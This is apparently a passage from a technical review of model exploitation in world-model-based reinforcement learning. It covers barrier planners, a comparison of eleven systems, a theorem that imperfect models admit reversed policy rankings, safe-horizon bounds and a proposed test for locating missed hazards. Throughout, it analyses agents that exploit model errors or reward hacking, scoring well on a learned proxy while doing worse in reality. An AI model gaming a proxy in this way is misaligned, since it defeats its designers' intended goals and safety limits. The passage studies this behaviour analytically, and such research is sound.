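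In the main comparison, which used margins of at least 0.1 metres, the hybrid had a violation in 21% of episodes and each of the sampling planners in 25%, a difference that was not significant. The size of the margin mattered much more than the choice of planner. On PointGoal1, the hybrid's violation rate fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of half a metre, while its return fell from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. On PointGoal2, the violation rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. PointGoal2 has so many obstacles that a wide margin often leaves no permitted route. At half a metre, on 26% of steps, the planner found no nearby plan that satisfied the barrier, and it had no fallback policy.

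Younger did not test the barrier's errors the same way as the returns. An equivalent test would subtract the real distance to the nearest violation from the predicted distance and compare the difference across planners. The robot's sensors measure the real distance, so the data for such a test are available.

Younger instead checked how often a violation followed a plan that the barrier had approved. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation occurred within ten steps of about one in 2,000 approved plans, compared with one in 30 plans that broke the barrier constraint. For each planner, 93–98% of violations followed a plan that the barrier had flagged, so most violations were not hazards that the barrier had missed.

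The remaining violations give a rough test of whether a stronger search finds more missed hazards. The hybrid had 12 violations in 720 episodes. The two sampling planners together had 11 in 1,440 episodes when they drew 512 plans per round, and 20 when they drew 128 times as many plans. Exploitation of the barrier would produce such an increase, but these counts are too small to rule out chance.

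## What the cases share and where they differ

The last of the eleven systems in this table is Younger's hybrid planner. Few researchers have checked for exploitation as directly as Younger did. The systems ran on different tasks with different amounts of data, so comparing them can suggest patterns but can't establish causes.

| System | What it learned | What optimised against it | Predicted and real outcomes compared? | Main defence | Result |
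|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models (Doom) | Dynamics, chance of dying | Evolutionary search over controllers | Yes, at five temperatures | Extra randomness | Best real score came at a raised temperature |
| PETS | Dynamics | Cross-entropy method before every action | Only in later work | Ensemble average, replanning | Needed little data, but failed under a gradient search |
| MBPO | Dynamics, reward, critic | Policy training | Yes, mainly on Hopper | Short rollouts from real states | Predicted and real returns highly correlated |
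| MOPO | The same, from fixed data | Policy training | No | Uncertainty penalty on reward | Beat MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets |
| Dreamer with a gradient planner | Latent dynamics, reward, critic | Policy training, then planning | Yes, on one task | Short horizon, replanning | Small return gap, at low returns |
| CAP | Dynamics, cost | Constrained cross-entropy method | No | Uncertainty penalty on cost | Far fewer violations than without the penalty |
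| LAMBDA | Latent dynamics, reward, cost, critics | Policy training | No | Highest cost among five sampled models | Met the limit on all six tasks by the end |
| SafeDreamer | The same | Planning or policy training | No | Very low cost limit | Cost near zero on several image tasks |
| CA-MAMBA | The same, for teams | Policy training | Yes, for cost | Penalty weight set from real cost | Predicted cost too low in 17 of 18 runs |
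| UNISafe | Latent dynamics, failure classifier | Training of a fallback policy | Yes, on a simple car task | Counts uncertain predictions as failures | Unsafe states judged safe fell from 30% to 5% |
| Hybrid barrier planner | Latent dynamics, reward, distance to danger | Sampling, then gradient refinement | Yes, for returns | Safety margin | Return gap similar to that of sampling planners |

The last six systems learned some measure of safety. Only the studies of CA-MAMBA and UNISafe compared predicted safety directly with the truth, and both found that the learned model was too optimistic. The studies of CAP, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer reported real costs, which matter more to a user but don't show how often the predictions were wrong.

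### Search, horizon, data and uncertainty

The clearest damage from stronger search appeared where researchers held the model fixed. In Kurutach and colleagues' Swimmer experiment, predicted performance rose while real performance fell, and Boney and colleagues' gradient search failed on Half Cheetah. Younger's hybrid seems to be an exception. It accepts a gradient step only if the plan's predicted score improves, so its final plan never scores worse under the model than the sampled plan it starts from. Yet its return gap was not significantly larger than that of the sampling planners. This may be because Younger limits how sharply each network's output can change with its input. A smooth model can still be wrong over a wide region, but it has fewer narrow peaks of false reward for a gradient search to climb. This explanation is a guess, since Younger introduced the limit to keep the planner's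 linear approximations accurate.

Longer rollouts give errors more room to grow, including errors in what the reward head predicts. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the return error that, without discounting and with errors that neither grow nor shrink as they propagate, is of the order

L ε_dyn H² + ε_rew H,

where H is the number of steps, ε_dyn and ε_rew are the one-step errors of the dynamics and the reward head, and L limits how sharply the predicted reward changes with the state. If L is 1 and both one-step errors are equal, the dynamics term is 10 times the reward term at 10 steps and 100 times at 100 steps, up to constant factors. On long rollouts, drifting states can therefore distort the predicted return far more than the reward head's own one-step errors do.

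Short rollouts avoid this drift but rely more on the critic's predictions, which caused the failures that Sims and colleagues found with a perfect model. The benefit of longer rollouts can also level off for reasons other than model error. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which lengthening the rollouts used to train a critic brought diminishing gains even with the true dynamics.

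Some methods set the length of rollouts according to the model's uncertainty. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, limit rollouts by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of an ensemble. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, this divergence is d²/(2σ²). If two networks' means differ by one centimetre, the divergence is 0.5 when both predict a standard deviation of one centimetre, but 50 when both predict one millimetre. The agent matched model-free methods with 10 to 20 times less data and kept to its constraints about as well as they did.

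The kind of uncertainty estimate also matters, but few experiments isolate its effect as clearly as UNISafe's block-pulling test. None of the estimates in the table detects an error that all the networks share.

New data can correct such an error, but CAP, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer all broke their limits while collecting it.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

More data and better uncertainty estimates can make a model more accurate, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, proves that accuracy short of perfection rarely removes every opportunity for exploitation. It calls a model exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a reward function, if the set contains policies A and B such that

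J(A) > J(B) and Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A).

A has a higher return than B in the real environment but a lower return in the model. The reward function is the same in both, so only the dynamics can cause the reversal.

The main theorem requires the policy set to contain an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or one of the two returns is the same for every policy.

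At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the real return fastest with the one that raises the predicted return fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, which gives a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the directions to agree everywhere in the open set. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, that agreement then extends to all policies, and the model ranks every pair correctly.

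The theorem still applies when the choice is restricted to good policies, because it covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies. But if the first set is defined by real returns, choosing the wrong policy from it lowers the real return by at most that distance.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimiser will find it or that the difference is large. *RENEW* cites it as evidence that exploitation is "essentially unavoidable", but adds that in practice exploitation concentrates where the model is uncertain. The theorem also leaves out many practical controllers because it assumes an open set of policies, which includes policies that differ in only one state. A controller with few adjustable weights, such as the one in the Doom experiment, generally can't change its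 behaviour in one state without changing it in others.

### The relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward it was given but badly on the one its designer intended. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 through the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions in one environment rather than two sets of dynamics with one reward function. The theorem above covers both cases because its proof uses returns and doesn't depend on why they differ. In a world model, an error in the reward head or cost head resembles a faulty reward function, while exploiting an error in the predicted next state is model exploitation in the narrower sense.

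*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. The construction counts how often policies A and B take each action in each state of the real environment, then rewards whatever B does more often. B therefore scores higher than A under the new reward function, as it did under the faulty model. Some cases of reward hacking can't be rewritten as exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which button an agent presses, and each policy always presses a single button, a faulty reward function can favour the wrong button, but no error in the dynamics can change either policy's return.

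A designer might try to avoid reversals by choosing from a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any finite list allows an imperfect reward function that never reverses a ranking. The 2026 paper proves that dynamics models have no such general guarantee. In its counterexample, however, the guarantee fails only because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, so the failure is harmless. Which finite lists allow an imperfect but unexploitable model remains an open question.

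### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines exploitation with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if the environment prefers A by more than ε and the model prefers B by more than ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real next states, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

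H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11. With a tolerance of 0.1, the safe horizon is about 3.7.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 105.6 |

The formula follows from a limit on the return gap. With h = 1/(1 − γ), the real and predicted returns of any policy differ by at most

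B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

The model can reverse the ranking of two policies by more than ε in each direction only if its errors on them add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then exceed ε, which is impossible if B is at most ε. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε.

A simple example reaches this limit. A robot earns 1 per step until it gets stuck, after which it earns nothing. One of its two actions is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk of getting stuck at each step. The model swaps the two, so at an effective horizon of 11 it values the safe action at 10 and the risky one at 11, when the true values are 11 and 10. With a longer horizon, the difference between the two actions' values would exceed 1.

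Many of the systems in the table use much longer horizons. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a model error of 0.01 allows reversals of almost 50 out of a maximum return of 100. Limiting reversals to 1 would require a model error of about 0.0001. As a rule of thumb, doubling the safe horizon at the same small tolerance requires cutting the model error to about a quarter.

The formula only limits how bad the worst case can be. In the paper's three-state examples, a model with an error of 0.81 allowed a reversal of only 0.66, while one with a smaller error of 0.64 allowed a reversal of 4.35. The formula's limits for the two were similar, at 8.79 and 8.52. Another model, with an error of 0.14, ranked all the policies in the example correctly. The size of the largest error is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a particular model is.

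The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. Total variation distance is a poor measure of model error for continuous positions. If a model predicts a single position for a robot and misses by a millimetre, its error is 1, the largest possible, and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε.

### From a reversed ranking to a broken limit

The paper does not apply its results to safety limits, so extending them to costs is an inference. The mathematics carries over because a cost, like a reward, is a number assigned to each state and action. A model that doesn't rank all policies correctly by cost will therefore rank some policy as safer than a less dangerous one. If an agent maximises reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, the combined score is itself a reward, so the theorem applies directly.

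Whether a policy meets a cost limit depends on the size of its cost, not just its rank. Suppose the limit is 10 and the model underestimates every policy's cost by 3. It ranks all the policies correctly, but a policy with a real cost of 12 is accepted because its estimated cost is 9. Now suppose the model instead reverses the order of two policies with real costs of 4 and 5. Choosing either one stays within the limit. A correct ranking is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for staying within the limit.

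Errors matter most for policies near the safety limit C, where a reward-seeking planner also tends to search. If the cost function is correct and costs lie between 0 and 1, the bound B applies to the cost gap too. A policy is then safe on average if its predicted discounted cost is at most C − B. With γ = 0.99 and a model error of 0.01, B is almost 50, about half the margin that CAP's bound requires. If C were 25, this test would still reject every policy, even one with a predicted cost of zero. Reducing B to 5 would require a model error of about 0.0005.

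In their October 2026 survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues define a term that covers both kinds of mistake. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is permitted, which candidates are safest or which action the agent selects. This depends on the planner and its candidates as well as the model, so an error that is harmless with one planner can be dangerous with another.

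### Finding where a failure began

The survey divides the system's work into six stages: gathering data, estimating the current state, predicting what could happen, choosing a plan, carrying it out, and learning from the outcome. It assigns each failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety goes wrong, since later stages only pass the error on.

In the warehouse example, the failure began with the data, because none of the recorded drives crossed oil. The model then wrongly predicted grip, and the planner chose the shortcut. If the model had marked its prediction as unreliable and the planner had used it anyway, that would have been a new error in the planning stage.

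*RENEW* introduces model exploitation with examples that include a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. The rule can also change how we read this kind of accident. The earliest error was probably in the car's observations or its record of the situation, and nothing in the description suggests that the planner exploited a flaw in the dynamics model.

Investigators can rarely identify the stage from a crash alone. They also need the observations, the estimated state, the predictions for rejected plans, and both the planned and the executed action. Even then, the rule doesn't measure the effect of selection. Two robots could have the same gap in their data, but one could choose plans at random while the other searches for the fastest. The rule would attribute a crash on the oil to that gap in both cases, although the search makes the crash much more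 likely.

The survey cites MOPO, MOReL, COMBO and CAP as evidence that optimisation exposes agents to model errors, but concludes that this evidence "does not isolate the world model as the cause of every later system failure". It also notes that few of the works it cites measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans selected using the model's predictions.

### A test that would separate the causes

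Liu and colleagues' planner illustrates the difficulty. It learns both the dynamics and a cost of 0 or 1, so a violation can come from either. A decisive experiment would run one planner with every combination of true and learned dynamics and true and learned cost:

1. Train a dynamics model and a cost head on the same data, then keep both fixed.
2. From each of many starting states, let the planner choose a plan under each combination.
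3. From the same states, draw random plans and keep those that the combination predicts to be safe.
4. Reset the simulator and execute every plan without replanning.
5. Compare the share of missed hazards among the selected plans with the share among the random ones.

| Dynamics | Cost | Possible source of a missed hazard within the plan |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | None, if the simulator is deterministic |
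| True | Learned | Cost head |
| Learned | True | Dynamics model |
| Learned | Learned | Either, or the cost head's response to unrealistic states |

Leaving out the cost critic would keep its errors from affecting the result. With true dynamics and a learned cost, the cost head would score observations from the simulator. Learned dynamics and a true cost are easiest to combine when the model predicts physical positions, because a formula can calculate the cost from them. A latent state may not correspond to any real situation, and then it has no true cost.

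Exploitation would appear as a higher share of missed hazards among selected plans than among random ones. In the earlier example with six missed hazards among 706 accepted plans, the shares would be 94% for selected plans and 0.8% for random ones. But selected plans also tend to be faster and pass closer to hazards, where predictions may be worse for any plan, so the random plans should include some with similar speeds and distances. Real effects may be much smaller than in the example. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with 80% probability would take about 770 plans of each kind.

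Earlier experiments covered parts of this design. OmniSafe ran CAP with learned dynamics and a known cost function, and Huang and colleagues tested a planner with the true simulator. Neither compared selected plans with random ones. The closest published proposal is in Wang and colleagues' survey, which recommends scoring a fixed set of candidate plans in both the learned model and an independent simulator, and counting the unsafe plans that the learned model accepts. A fixed set can't show the effect of a more extensive search, so the test should be repeated with more candidates and the same model.

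A finer substitution could locate the step where a plan's prediction went wrong. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) uses a fixed detector to identify rewards and game endings from each pair of consecutive video frames, so replacing one imagined pair with the real pair changes the estimated return only at that step. Across 26 Atari games and three families of world models, the return errors were concentrated at steps where a reward arrived or the game ended. If errors in safety costs are similarly concentrated, a model could predict nearly every frame of a drive correctly and still fail to predict a collision.
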